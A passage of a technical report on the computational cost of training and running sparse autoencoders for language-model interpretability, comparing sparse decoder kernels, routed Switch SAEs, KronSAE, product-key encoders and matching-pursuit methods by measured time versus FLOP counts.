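The 10% probably doesn't apply to every width. At F = 65,536, the four extra products add only 3% to the encoder's FLOPs, but each fetches 512 rows per token, eight times as many as the main loss with k = 64. From main memory, this would take 2.9 ms per product, more than twice as long as the encoder's forward pass (calculated here). If only a few thousand latents are dead, their rows may fit in the cache, and the products would take far less time. In a dictionary with millions of latents, the encoder takes so long that the extra fetches add relatively little time, even from main memory.

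### Building the index can take longer than decoding

So far we have assumed that getting the list of active latents takes no extra computation. This holds for TopK, which produces the list as part of its search, but JumpReLU outputs an array of F numbers per token, nearly all zeros, that must be scanned to find the nonzero entries.

A 2026 benchmark of JumpReLU inference on an RTX 4090 replaced the dense decoder product with kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programming. The benchmark used 32 tokens, with F = 65,536, d = 768 and 64 active latents per token.

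| Method | Time | Speed-up over dense |
|---|---|---|
| Dense product | 0.288 ms | 1.0× |
| PyTorch's own sparse routines, including the index | 0.210 ms | 1.4× |
| Triton decoder with the index already built | 0.023 ms (calculated here) | 12.8× |
| Index and decoder, exact memory allocation | 0.151 ms | 1.9× |
| Index and decoder, fixed allocation with a check | 0.115 ms | 2.5× |
| Index and decoder, fixed allocation without a check | 0.041 ms | 7.0× |

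With exact allocation, one kernel counts the active latents, the CPU reads the total and allocates memory for that many entries, and another kernel fills in the lists. The CPU normally queues GPU work without waiting for results. Reading the total makes it wait until the GPU has finished counting, and the GPU is then idle until the CPU sends more work.

Fixed allocation avoids the count by reserving the same number of slots for every token, for instance 512. In the benchmark's largest test, this used only 7.8 MB more than the roughly 483 MB used by exact allocation. But if a token has more active latents than slots, the kernel silently drops the extra ones and the output is wrong. Checking for this requires reading a number back to the CPU, which brings back the wait. The check adds 0.074 ms, more than three times the running time of the decoder kernel itself (calculated here). A FLOP count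 doesn't capture this delay because the check and the wait involve almost no arithmetic.

The decoder kernel's advantage also shrinks as more latents become active. The kernel was 25.5 times as fast as the dense product with 16 active latents, 5.0 times with 256 and 1.7 times with 1,024. With 4,096 it ran at 0.6 times the dense speed, so the two speeds are equal at around 2,000 active latents, or 3% of the dictionary.

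The roofline model predicts a crossover at about this point. With only 32 tokens, the dense product is also memory-bound, so it takes about as long as reading F rows. The sparse kernel reads B × k rows, so the two should take equal time at k = F/B, which is 2,048 here. For a large batch on an H100, the earlier formula puts the crossover at about 220 active latents, or 0.34% of the dictionary (both calculated here). A crossover measured on small inference batches is therefore a poor guide to the crossover in training, where a dense product reuses each weight thousands of times. In the benchmark, the decoder kernel's speedup over the dense product had already fallen from 12.8 to 7.7 times at 256 tokens.

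### The 22.6-fold "end-to-end" speed-up

The benchmark's largest speed-ups are in a table labeled as end-to-end results on real SAEs. The table covers five JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma and Qwen models, and the stated method replaces only the decoder product in the forward pass. The reported speed-ups range from 5.7× to 22.6× without the check and from 2.5× to 14.5× with it.

These speed-ups can't be for a whole forward pass with an ordinary dense encoder. The encoder has as many weights as the decoder and takes about as long on a small batch, so removing the decoder's time completely would only halve the total.

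The SAE with the 22.6× result has 262,144 latents and d = 2,304. Its encoder matrix occupies 2.4 GB in FP32, and an RTX 4090 takes at least 2.4 ms to read it at about 1 TB/s. A pass that still reads this matrix can be 22.6 times faster only if the original took more than 54 ms. But the encoder and decoder together should take about 6.7 ms at the speed of the dense product in the smaller test. The matrix size and all the times are this report's calculations.

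The table more likely compares only the decoder step. The wait for the CPU can help test this, since it should take about as long for every SAE. For the 262,144-latent SAE, the gap between the checked and unchecked speed-ups corresponds to 2.5% of the dense baseline. If the check again takes 0.074 ms, the baseline was about 3.0 ms. One dense decoder product should take 3.4 ms and a full pass twice that. The same calculation for the other four SAEs also gives baselines within 12% of the expected time for one product (all calculated here). The dense baseline could still have been unusually slow, but it would have to match the expected time for one product in all five cases.

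Read this way, the 22.6× result implies a speed-up of about 1.9× for the full forward pass (calculated here). *Flash-SAE* measures a full pass directly. alepot55's decoder took 1.3 ms instead of 18.0 ms, but the encoder still took 21.7 ms, against 22.9 ms in the dense version. The full forward pass fell from 40.9 ms to 23.0 ms, a speed-up of 1.78×.

### T-Tech's fused training kernels

A plain sparse decoder writes its reconstruction to memory, and a separate kernel then reads it back to compute the error. The Russian company T-Tech wrote Triton kernels that each combine the two steps, for TopK and for HierarchicalTopK, a training method that makes one SAE usable at many sparsity levels. The HierarchicalTopK loss averages the errors of reconstructions from the strongest latent alone, the strongest two, and so on up to k.

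T-Tech's *flex-sae*, the model card for these kernels, gives times per training step and peak memory for F = 65,536 and d = 2,304:

| Method | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, compiled PyTorch | 8.8 ms, 2.9 GiB | 11.7 ms, 2.9 GiB | 18.9 ms, 2.9 GiB |
| TopK, Triton | 5.6 ms, 2.9 GiB | 6.3 ms, 2.9 GiB | 8.0 ms, 2.9 GiB |
| HierarchicalTopK, compiled PyTorch | 12.8 ms, 6.3 GiB | 23.4 ms, 10.8 GiB | 43.9 ms, 19.8 GiB |
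| HierarchicalTopK, Triton | 6.7 ms, 2.9 GiB | 8.0 ms, 2.9 GiB | 10.6 ms, 2.9 GiB |

The PyTorch versions are also sparse, since they start from the same lists of indices and values and fetch only the active rows. The table therefore compares two sparse decoders, and the Triton versions might not have the same lead over a dense one. The kernels don't include the encoder or the search for the largest latents. T-Tech doesn't state the GPU or the batch size.

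At k = 128, the Triton kernel makes HierarchicalTopK about four times faster and reduces its memory use by 85%. HierarchicalTopK takes 2.3 times as long as TopK in PyTorch, but only 1.3 times as long in Triton (ratios calculated here). The PyTorch version stores a partial reconstruction for every token at every sparsity level, which adds 0.14 GiB for each additional active latent. The Triton kernel keeps a running sum instead and never writes the partial results to main memory. Most of the extra time in PyTorch therefore comes from the implementation, so timing only that version would overstate how much the method slows this part of training.

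The TopK kernel takes roughly 4.8 ms plus 0.025 ms for each active latent (calculated here). Even at k = 128, about 60% of the time doesn't depend on sparsity. Some of this fixed time probably goes to the decoder's gradient, an array that covers all 65,536 latents no matter how few are active.

The accompanying paper, *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), reports a smaller penalty. At k = 128, each step took 10.48 ms with OpenAI's TopK kernel, 9.92 ms with the paper's fused TopK kernel and 10.05 ms with its fused HierarchicalTopK kernel. The nested method, HierarchicalTopK, was therefore 1.3% slower than fused TopK, compared with 33% on the model card.

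The batch size probably explains the difference. The paper lists a batch of 64 tokens for this test, and fetching their active rows once takes about 0.02 ms on an H100, the GPU used for its training runs (calculated here). Nearly all of the 10 ms must be spent on work common to all three kernels, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between them. The model card's times depend strongly on k and are better evidence of how the kernels perform.

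Balagansky and colleagues also tried computing the nested loss at only every eighth sparsity level. Reconstruction quality stayed the same and the theoretical FLOPs of the loss fell eightfold. They note, however, that a step with the full loss already took almost the same time as one with plain TopK, so there was little time to save.

### How TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU suit sparse kernels

TopK is the easiest rule to combine with sparse kernels. Its search for the k largest activations returns their indices and values directly. Because every token has exactly k of them, the code can reserve memory before the step begins, and every token takes the same time to decode. But the GPU has to run the search, which JumpReLU avoids. A fixed number of latents per token also helps in cross-layer transcoders. It allowed *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) to use sparse decoding without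 monitoring the number of active latents or handling arrays of changing size.

BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active latents in the batch. The code can still reserve memory for B × k entries, so it never has to wait for the CPU to read a count. But it needs to record where each token's entries begin. A kernel that assigns one group of threads to each token will also finish some tokens long before others. At inference, a fixed threshold replaces the search, and the number of active latents becomes as unpredictable as with JumpReLU.

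BatchTopK training doesn't always use sparse kernels. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, published by the interpretability company Goodfire) reports timings for dense BatchTopK steps on one H100 with 4,096 tokens and k = 100. At 524,288 latents, with BF16 weights and 8-bit optimiser averages, a step took 0.255 seconds and used 44.6 GiB. Recomputing the widest arrays in blocks instead of storing them reduced memory to 22.9 GiB but raised the time to 0.354 seconds. The memory saved is more than five times the size of the pre-activation array (calculated here). Sparse kernels would remove most of the full-width arrays without recomputing anything, because only the pre-activations need the full width.

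JumpReLU is the hardest to fit because its number of active latents has no upper limit, so the code must either wait for a count or risk dropping latents. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes a format for sparse language models that sends most tokens through a fast sparse path and keeps a dense backup for the rare tokens with many active entries. A similar fallback could make a fixed allocation safe for JumpReLU SAEs without a check on the CPU.

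Sparse kernels are less useful early in training, because sparsity takes time to develop. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post comparing training recipes, the number of active latents under the original JumpReLU recipe often barely drops until more than a billion tokens into a run of about two billion. A sparse kernel is slower than a dense product until that number falls below the crossover, so it might help for only the second half of such a run. The list of active latents also doesn't contain everything the backward pass needs, because the gradients for the thresholds come from pre-activations just above or just below them, including some that JumpReLU sets to zero.

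## Encoders that do less arithmetic: routed and factorised designs

With sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass is the only full-sized matrix product left in a training step. Shrinking it requires changing the dictionary itself. One approach splits the dictionary into parts and sends each token to one or a few of them. Another computes the F pre-activations from a much smaller set of numbers. Both can cut the encoder's FLOPs by half or more, usually with some loss of reconstruction quality. There is much less evidence that they save time, because most published comparisons count only FLOPs.

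### Switch SAEs

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, borrowed the idea of routing from mixture-of-experts language models. These models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. A Switch SAE consists of N small TopK SAEs and a router, which is a matrix with N rows and d columns:

```
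p  = softmax( W_router (x − b_router) )    one probability per expert
i  = the expert with the highest p
x̂  = p_i · E_i(x − b_pre) + b_pre          only expert i runs
```

Multiplying the output by p_i lets gradients reach the router. An extra loss term pushes the router to send equal numbers of tokens to all experts. Each token needs pre-activations for only F/N latents, so the encoder's arithmetic and the memory for pre-activations both fall by a factor of N. Mudide and colleagues give the FLOPs of a whole training step as:

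```
TopK SAE     =  6Bd × 2F
Switch SAE   =  6Bd × (N + 2F/N)
```

They treat the router's term, N, as negligible because the router holds at most 0.3% of the parameters. But the router runs on every token, while each expert runs on only a few, so with 24,576 latents and 128 experts the router does a quarter of the arithmetic. This makes the saving 96-fold rather than the 128-fold they quote. Adding experts beyond about 222 would increase the FLOPs. The formula also assumes that all six products of the step are dense. Compared with a TopK SAE that uses sparse kernels, the saving with 128 experts and k = 32 would be about 35-fold (all calculated here).

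Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small for 100,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. In one comparison, they matched FLOPs per token by giving the TopK SAE 24,576 latents and the Switch SAEs two, four or eight experts of that size. The Switch SAEs reconstructed the activations better, and GPT-2 predicted text better from their reconstructions. In separate scaling runs, a Switch SAE could often match a TopK SAE's error while using about a tenth of the compute.

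At equal width, the result reversed. Switch SAEs with 24,576 latents split among 16 to 128 experts were consistently worse than the TopK SAE, though mostly better than older ReLU designs. The size of the loss depended on where in the model the activations came from. With eight experts and k = 64, explained variance at layer 8 fell only from 98.9% to 98.7% in the residual stream, but from 78.2% to 73.3% at the MLP output. Transcoders also have to produce MLP outputs, so routing might hurt them more than it hurts residual-stream SAEs.

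Part of the loss comes from duplicated latents. If a concept occurs in tokens that go to different experts, each of those experts has to learn it separately. Mudide and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of a Switch SAE's decoder directions had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in a TopK SAE.

### The released code ran every expert

In a forum discussion of the method, a reader asked whether Switch SAEs also trained faster in wall-clock time. The reader had found that the released code ran the encoder for all the experts, then masked the results from those the router had not chosen. Training therefore used far more FLOPs than the scaling charts showed, so the reader called the charts misleading. The quality results would still hold for code that skipped the other experts, since masking and skipping give the same output. The reader also asked for charts in H100 time,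 arguing that memory bandwidth could well be the main bottleneck.

The author replied that wider TopK SAEs had taken substantially longer to train on a single GPU, which suggested that the encoder's forward pass was a major bottleneck. This is weak evidence, because the step's memory traffic also grows with F. The author added that Switch SAEs save memory and that a version with experts on separate GPUs was in progress, which they hoped would greatly reduce wall-clock time.

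The June 2025 version of the paper still compares designs by FLOPs and gives no running times. In it, Mudide and colleagues say they expect significant speed-ups on large clusters with one expert per GPU. The only reported speed-up from real routing comes from another reader in the same discussion, who wrote a version that loops over the experts. The reader said it was much faster than a plain matrix product at large widths and batch sizes, but posted no numbers.

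The roofline model gives a rough estimate of what real routing could achieve. The table applies the model to the GPT-2 experiments on one H100 in BF16. The estimates include the six products, the Adam update, the decoder projection and rescaling, and the passes over the pre-activations, and they assume that the routing itself takes no time. All values were calculated for this report.

| Design | Total latents | FLOPs per step | Shortest step |
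|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 24,576 | 1.86 trillion | 2.9 ms |
| Switch SAE, 8 experts, equal FLOPs | 196,608 | 1.86 trillion | 5.9 ms |
| Switch SAE, 16 experts, equal width | 24,576 | 0.12 trillion | 0.62 ms |
| Switch SAE, 128 experts, equal width | 24,576 | 0.02 trillion | 0.55 ms |

At equal FLOPs, the Switch SAE takes twice as long per step as the TopK SAE, because Adam updates eight times as many weights. This gap depends on the batch size. With 131,072 tokens per step, it would shrink to about 7% (calculated here), and most of the advantage that Mudide and colleagues found at equal FLOPs would remain at equal training time.

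At equal width, 16 experts cut the FLOPs 16-fold and the time 4.7-fold. Going from 16 to 128 experts cuts the FLOPs by another factor of six but saves only about a tenth of the remaining time, because most of that time goes to Adam and the rescaling. Since Mudide and colleagues found more duplication with more experts, the best number of experts for a given training time is probably lower than a FLOP count suggests.

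### Grouping tokens by expert

Routing adds work that the formulas leave out. The tokens for one expert are scattered through the batch, so the GPU has to gather them before multiplying them by that expert's weights, then put the results back in order. Because experts receive different numbers of tokens, the GPU needs a grouped matrix product, a kernel that runs many products of different sizes together. If one expert receives far more tokens than the others, the GPU that holds it finishes last.

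The kernel also computes each product in fixed-size tiles, often 128 tokens tall. An expert that receives 130 tokens occupies two tiles, so almost half of its arithmetic is on padding. In the GPT-2 experiments, eight experts would get about 1,024 tokens each, and padding would add around 6% to the arithmetic. With 128 experts, each would get about 64 tokens, and padding would at least double the arithmetic (calculated here).

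Routing overhead can cancel the whole saving from doing less arithmetic. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) compares an image classifier that runs two of its eight experts with one that runs all eight. Routing reduced the expert arithmetic by a factor of four, but scoring the experts, selecting them and combining their outputs offset the potential gain in measured latency. The implementation was simple and used no purpose-built kernels.

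Better kernels recover much of the saving. *SonicMoE* (Guo, Mishra et al., 2025) explains why mixture-of-experts models use GPUs poorly. As experts get smaller and more numerous, each one multiplies fewer tokens by a narrower matrix, so arithmetic intensity falls and the multiplications become memory-bound. The paper's kernels fetch the scattered tokens while loading the input for each multiplication, instead of first copying them into a contiguous block. They also overlap memory transfers with arithmetic. Excluding the router, the forward pass on H100s averaged 88% of the speed of an idealised version built from NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplications.

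For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the kernels achieved 1.86 times the throughput of ScatterMoE, an earlier set. In full training runs, 64 H100s processed 213 billion tokens a day, compared with 225 billion for ScatterMoE on 96 H100s. That is 42% more per GPU, about half of the gain measured on the kernels alone. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, the lead over a highly optimised baseline was 25% in the forward pass and 15% in the backward pass. (The conference abstract of *SonicMoE* has 28.7% and 22.1%.)

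Guo and colleagues also remove the padding by rounding the number of tokens per expert to a multiple of the tile height, so some experts drop a few tokens and others take on extra ones. This made the kernels up to 16% faster in models with very many experts, without harming the model. Rounding would suit a Switch SAE less well. A language model sends each token to several experts and can do without one of them, but a Switch SAE uses only one, so a dropped token would have no reconstruction. A Switch SAE also has to find the k largest pre-activations between its two matrix products, which language-model experts don't do. Developers would have to adapt these kernels before using them for dictionaries.

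### Several experts at once

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Scale SAE to reduce the duplication in Switch SAEs. Scale SAE sends each token to two or more experts and keeps the k largest pre-activations across those experts. It also learns to amplify the difference between each latent's encoder direction and its expert's average direction, which makes the latents less alike. Xu, Tan and colleagues report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing routed SAEs.

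They compared the designs at equal FLOPs on GPT-2, which made the baseline unusually small. The Scale SAE had 24,576 latents but computed only 768 per token, so the TopK SAE got 768 latents in total, no more than the number of entries in the activation vector. At k = 32 and above, the Scale SAE's error was 37 to 43% lower than the next-best design's, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with a TopK SAE of ordinary width. In the same tests, the Switch SAE did no better than the 768-latent TopK SAE, even though it had 32 times as many latents. Routing to a single expert evidently works less well when the experts are this small.

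Small experts also use the hardware inefficiently. The Scale SAEs ran 2 of 64, 4 of 128 or 8 of 256 experts, so each expert was between 96 and 384 latents wide. By the formula for the encoder's arithmetic intensity, the matrix products reach at most 256 FLOPs per byte for the widest experts and 85 for the narrowest, however many tokens each expert receives (calculated here). All three versions would be memory-bound on an H100, so their running time would fall by less than their FLOPs.

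### KronSAE: pre-activations from pairs

T-Tech's researchers took a different approach in KronSAE, which keeps a single dictionary but gives it a smaller encoder. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation*, divide the latents into h groups, called heads. Each head computes two short lists of numbers from x, one with m entries and the other with n, and combines every entry of the first with every entry of the second:

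```
p  = ReLU( P x )           m numbers
q  = ReLU( Q x )           n numbers
z(i,j)  = √( p(i) q(j) )   m × n pre-activations
```

A pre-activation is positive only if both of its parents are, so the rule resembles a logical AND. TopK then selects from the pre-activations of all heads as usual. With F = hmn latents, the encoder needs d·h(m+n) multiply-adds per token, which is 1/m + 1/n times the d·F that a standard encoder needs.

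Kurochkin and colleagues report that KronSAE can cut the encoder's FLOPs by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. With 65,536 latents on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, explained variance fell from 84.4% with m = 2 and n = 4 to 83.5% with m = 4 and n = 8. By the formula, these encoders need 75% and 37.5% of the standard arithmetic (calculated here). In some tests on other layers, KronSAE matched TopK only with m = 1, where the ratio is 1 + 1/n and the encoder does slightly more arithmetic than a standard one.

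KronSAE's effect on explained variance also depends on the sparsity rule. At 32 active latents, KronSAE raised explained variance from 80.9% to 81.4% with TopK but lowered it from 81.3% to 79.0% with JumpReLU.

Kurochkin and colleagues also timed the forward and backward passes of a training step for KronSAE and a standard SAE on the same hardware. They plotted the times against the activation width d, and KronSAE's rose more slowly. The text doesn't state the times, though the project used about 330 H100 GPU-days in total. The plot is evidence that some of the saving in arithmetic becomes a saving in time, even without specialised kernels. But it varies d, not the number of latents, and the description doesn't mention the optimiser, which KronSAE only partly speeds up.

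With h = 4,096 and m = n = 4, the dictionary has 65,536 latents, but the encoder computes only 32,768 numbers, so its FLOPs fall by half. The table shows how much of a step the smaller encoder affects, using the same setting as the earlier sections (Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 tokens per step, k = 64, one H100) and sparse kernels in both designs. All times are lower bounds calculated for this report.

| Part of the step | TopK SAE | KronSAE |
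|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | 1.25 ms | 0.63 ms |
| Forming and scanning the 65,536 pre-activations | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms |
| The other five products | 1.4 ms | 1.4 to 1.8 ms |
| Writing the weight gradients | 0.4 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Adam, decoder projection and rescaling | 3.4 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Total | 6.6 ms | 5.5 to 5.9 ms |

Halving the encoder's FLOPs halves those of the whole step, since the encoder does nearly all of the remaining arithmetic, but it cuts the time by only 11 to 17%. The decoder and its optimiser state stay the same size, and the GPU must still form all 65,536 pre-activations and scan them for the k largest. The pairing takes under 0.1% of a standard encoder's arithmetic, so Kurochkin and colleagues reasonably leave it out of their simplified FLOP formula. However, the extra reading and writing cancels more than a third of the time saved in the encoder, unless one kernel forms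 the pairs and searches them without writing them to main memory.

The range for the other products comes from the encoder's gradient. Each active latent has two parents, so the kernel may have to process up to twice as many entries per token.

About half of the gross saving comes from Adam, which has only half as many encoder weights to update. This saving would show up in a parameter count but doesn't in a FLOP count. Larger batches don't help much. At 131,072 tokens per step, Adam hardly matters, but the time to fetch rows and form pairs grows with the batch. The total saving is then between 2 and 14% (calculated here).

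This affects how to read the equal-FLOPs comparisons in the first version of the paper, where KronSAE explained up to 4.3% more variance than TopK at a small budget and about the same at one ten times larger. To equalise the FLOPs, Kurochkin and colleagues trained KronSAE on more tokens. If each token takes only 11 to 17% less time, a comparison at equal time would allow far fewer extra tokens. The language model also has to produce an activation vector for each extra token.

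### Encoders with mostly empty weights

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shrinks the encoder by fixing most of its weights at zero. Each latent reads and writes only a few entries of the activation vector, chosen at random before training, and the encoder and decoder use the same weights. In the most extreme version for Qwen 2.5 3B, each of the 16,384 latents has 7 weights instead of 2,048. This version has 293 times fewer learned values in the decoder and keeps 84% of the dense SAE's score for how well the language model works with the reconstructions.

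The arithmetic could fall by the same factor of 293, but the encoder still produces F pre-activations. On an H100, writing them to memory takes about a seventh as long as the dense encoder's arithmetic at this width. The encoder could therefore become at most about seven times faster unless a kernel avoids the write (calculated here). Mendoza-Smith reports roughly 1.8 million tokens per second on an A10G, a modest data-centre GPU. Without a dense encoder timed on the same task, we can't tell whether this is faster. The saving in optimiser work is more certain, because Adam would have very few weights to update if the code stores only the non-zero ones.

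Much narrower dense dictionaries did at least as well on the same score. A dense SAE with 240 latents has the same number of decoder weights as an Expander SAE with 30 decoder weights per latent. The dense SAE scored 0.906 to the Expander's 0.894 on Qwen, and 0.767 to 0.707 on Llama 3.2 1B. Mendoza-Smith attributes most of this gap to the encoder, since a slower search for the active latents nearly closed it. An Expander SAE gives many more latents to interpret for the same storage, but with a fast encoder it doesn't reconstruct better.

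### Product keys: searching without scoring every latent

KronSAE and the Expander SAE compute every pre-activation before discarding most of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested a design that avoids this by using product keys, a technique developed for large memory layers. The design has two small encoders with about √F outputs each. Every latent corresponds to a pair of outputs, one from each encoder, and its pre-activation is their sum.

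To find the k largest sums, the code takes the k largest outputs of each small encoder, adds them in all k² combinations and keeps the k largest results. The search is exact because any latent outside those combinations has at least k others that score as high or higher. With F = 65,536 and k = 64, the two small encoders compute 512 outputs in total and the search considers 4,096 candidates. This takes 128 times fewer encoder FLOPs than a standard design (calculated here), and the code never builds the full array of 65,536 pre-activations.

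Factorising the encoder makes it less flexible. Each of the F encoder directions is the sum of two vectors from a set of only 2√F, so latents that share one of these vectors tend to respond to the same inputs, and the encoder can't represent arbitrary combinations of latents.

EleutherAI trained standard and product-key skip transcoders on three layers of SmolLM 2 135M, a very small language model, using 0.3 billion tokens. This is one of the few comparisons that plots error against training time. The product-key transcoders trained faster than standard ones with the same number of latents, and still finished sooner with up to four times as many. For some sizes, a wider product-key transcoder reached the same error as a narrower standard one in less time.

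The advantage disappeared at the largest sizes, where product-key transcoders with 512 times as many latents as input entries took longer to train than standard ones that had lower error. EleutherAI attributes part of the slowdown to memory. The decoder keeps its full size, so the batch had to shrink from 32 sequences to 2 to fit on a 48 GB A40. If every backward pass writes a gradient for the whole decoder, the smaller batch means 16 times as many of these writes per token (calculated here). EleutherAI trained standard transcoders only up to 128 times the input width, and expects that larger ones would have slowed down even more.

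The training schedule also limited the gain. EleutherAI started with k at four times the input width and lowered it over the first four fifths of training. The shortcut in the search only helps once k is below √F. Until then, every latent is a candidate, so the search ranks as many values as in a standard transcoder, although the smaller encoder still saves arithmetic. A run with a small k throughout could show a larger speed-up.

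The quality results were less encouraging. The training curves suggested that product-key transcoders would never catch up with the standard ones, even with more data. They sometimes reached a given error sooner, but not consistently across the three layers, and the researchers were unsure whether the design was worth using. Its latents did score slightly higher on automated interpretability tests, though.

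## Encoders that do more arithmetic: iterative inference and nested dictionaries

Routed and factorised designs reduce arithmetic but make the encoder slightly worse. Other methods use more arithmetic to improve the encoder. Because a single encoder pass can pick the wrong latents, they replace it with repeated refinement, from about ten steps per token to several hundred. Nested dictionaries keep the single pass but train several dictionaries inside one. Reported training times for these methods range from 1% of an ordinary SAE's to more than 50 times as long, and FLOP counts predict the differences poorly.

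### Why one pass can pick the wrong latents

A dictionary has many more directions than the activation vector has entries, so the directions must overlap. An encoder that compares x with each direction separately therefore also gives high scores to inactive latents whose directions resemble an active one's. Vafaii and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof suggests rain, which makes the sprinkler less likely even though the lawn is just as wet. They prove that an encoder with one fixed direction per latent generally can't make the same kind of correction exactly, lowering one latent's score because another explains the input. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and fixed-threshold BatchTopK SAEs, but not TopK, where whether a latent is active depends on the scores of all the others.

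O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that one linear map followed by a ReLU can't recover every sparse combination of latents, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that recovery is possible. This is a worst-case result, so a trained encoder could still be right on most inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) similarly describes an SAE as gaining speed by using only the codes its encoder can produce.

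Sparse coding, which predates SAEs by decades, has no encoder. It starts from a guess for z and improves it separately for each token:

```
e  = x − W_dec z                          the part of x not yet explained
z  ← max( 0, z + η (W_decᵀ e − λ) )       adjust the latents, keep them sparse
```

Here η is a step size and λ sets the sparsity. Each step needs two full-sized products, or 4dF FLOPs per token, which is twice an encoder pass. Matching pursuit adds one latent at a time. It finds the direction that best matches e, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats. This requires one full-sized product per latent, so a token with 85 active latents takes as much arithmetic as 85 encoder passes.

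### Sequential steps and running time

The steps for one token have to run in order, but the GPU can process thousands of tokens at each step, so with a large batch every product is as compute-bound as an ordinary encoder pass. Matching pursuit is slowed by having to scan all B × F scores after each product, and if tokens need different numbers of steps, the whole batch takes as long as its slowest token. With a single token, every step rereads the whole weight matrix.

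Other parts of training don't grow with the number of inference steps. The optimiser still runs once per batch, and a method with no encoder has only half as many weights to update. When this fixed work takes much of the time, as it does with small batches on each GPU, doubling the inference steps less than doubles the training time.

Matching pursuit can also avoid most of its arithmetic by storing the overlap between every pair of directions in a table, then updating the scores by subtracting one row of it. Each step then takes 2F FLOPs instead of 2dF, which is 2,304 times fewer for Gemma 2 2B. But the update is memory-bound, so on an H100 it would be only about 2.6 times faster than the product it replaces. The table would take 2.1 GB in BF16 for 32,768 latents and 550 GB for 524,288, and training would have to rebuild it whenever the dictionary changed (all calculated here).

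### How O'Neill and colleagues counted FLOPs

O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE, sparse coding and an MLP encoder (one with a hidden layer) on synthetic data, where the true latents are known. Most tests used d = 8, F = 16 and three active latents per sample. Sparse coding recovered the latents over 10% better than the other methods, at a FLOP count comparable to an MLP encoder with 256 hidden units. In the abstract, they describe the gains as substantial for a minimal increase in compute.

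The published formulas don't support a comparison at equal FLOPs. For inference on n samples, they are:

| Method | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| SAE, including the decoder | (4dF + F) × n |
| Sparse coding with a fixed dictionary | 2dF + F × n |
| SAE dictionary with T refinement steps | (dF + F + T(4dF + 2d + 11F)) × n |

The sparse coding formula omits the number of steps and counts the matrix product once instead of once per sample. For 1,024 samples, it gives about 3% of the SAE's FLOPs. One of the paper's experiments refined the codes of its test data for 1,000 steps, which takes about 1,300 times the SAE's FLOPs by the third formula. Both ratios were calculated for this report.

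The training formulas err in the other direction because they count some of sparse coding's work on every sample, but count the work of the SAE and the MLP encoder on only one sample per step. If each step uses all 1,024 training samples, sparse coding appears to need 57 times the SAE's FLOPs. A consistent count gives it about half the SAE's FLOPs, because it updates the codes only once per training step and has no encoder to train (calculated here). This error affects the claim about compute but not the accuracy results.

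O'Neill and colleagues also trained all three methods on 406 million tokens of GPT-2 small activations. Sparse coding with 100 steps per batch had a higher reconstruction error than the SAE (0.070 against 0.061), but fewer of its latents were above a small threshold. The MLP encoder's error was 0.055, and its latents scored much higher on automated interpretability tests. The MLP encoder needs about 11 times the arithmetic of the SAE's encoder, while sparse coding needs 200 times (calculated here). O'Neill and colleagues caution that they had not optimised sparse coding for this scale.

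### Matching pursuit on Gemma 2 2B

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) to capture hierarchical concepts. After the encoder selects a latent, the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just removed, so the next latent must capture a different part of the input. Further steps can't increase reconstruction error, and a user can choose the number of active latents after training.

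In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. A conventional SAE took about 2 hours to train on one H100. The MP-SAEs took about 24 hours when capped at 300 or 400 steps, and could take more than 100 hours with neither a cap nor an error threshold for stopping. Chanin first attributed the slowdown to the lack of parallelism, then agreed with a reader that the total FLOPs also grow with each step.

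Both explanations seem to matter. One matrix product over the whole training set takes at least 46 seconds in BF16. If the capped runs used every step they were allowed, each step added roughly 200 to 260 seconds, including its share of the backward pass (calculated here). The GPU therefore was not multiplying at full speed for most of that time.

A variant with exactly 85 steps per token trained more than three times faster than the capped version with the same average number of active latents, and reconstructed slightly better. The 85-step variant's inference alone takes 14 times as many FLOPs as a whole dense SAE step, but its training took less than four times as long as the conventional SAE's. The conventional SAE's matrix products would take less than five minutes at peak BF16 throughput, so most of its two hours of training went to other work (all calculated here).

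The extra time improved reconstruction but did not make the latents more useful. At equal sparsity, all the MP-SAEs explained more variance than BatchTopK SAEs but did worse at sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few latents detect a known concept. They also had more feature absorption, where a latent for a general concept stays off because a more specific latent represents that concept instead. Chanin suspects that the more expressive encoder improves reconstruction partly through absorption, and advises against MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpretability work. The slow encoder also made two standard evaluations impractical. Chanin says the comparison was not rigorous.

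Training can be fast even when inference is iterative. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds its dictionary from activations, adding any that matching pursuit reconstructs too poorly. This takes 1% of an SAE's training time, which made it practical to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. Encoding an activation with the finished dictionary still requires matching pursuit.

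### BeFOND, Matryoshka and mean-field inference on H200s

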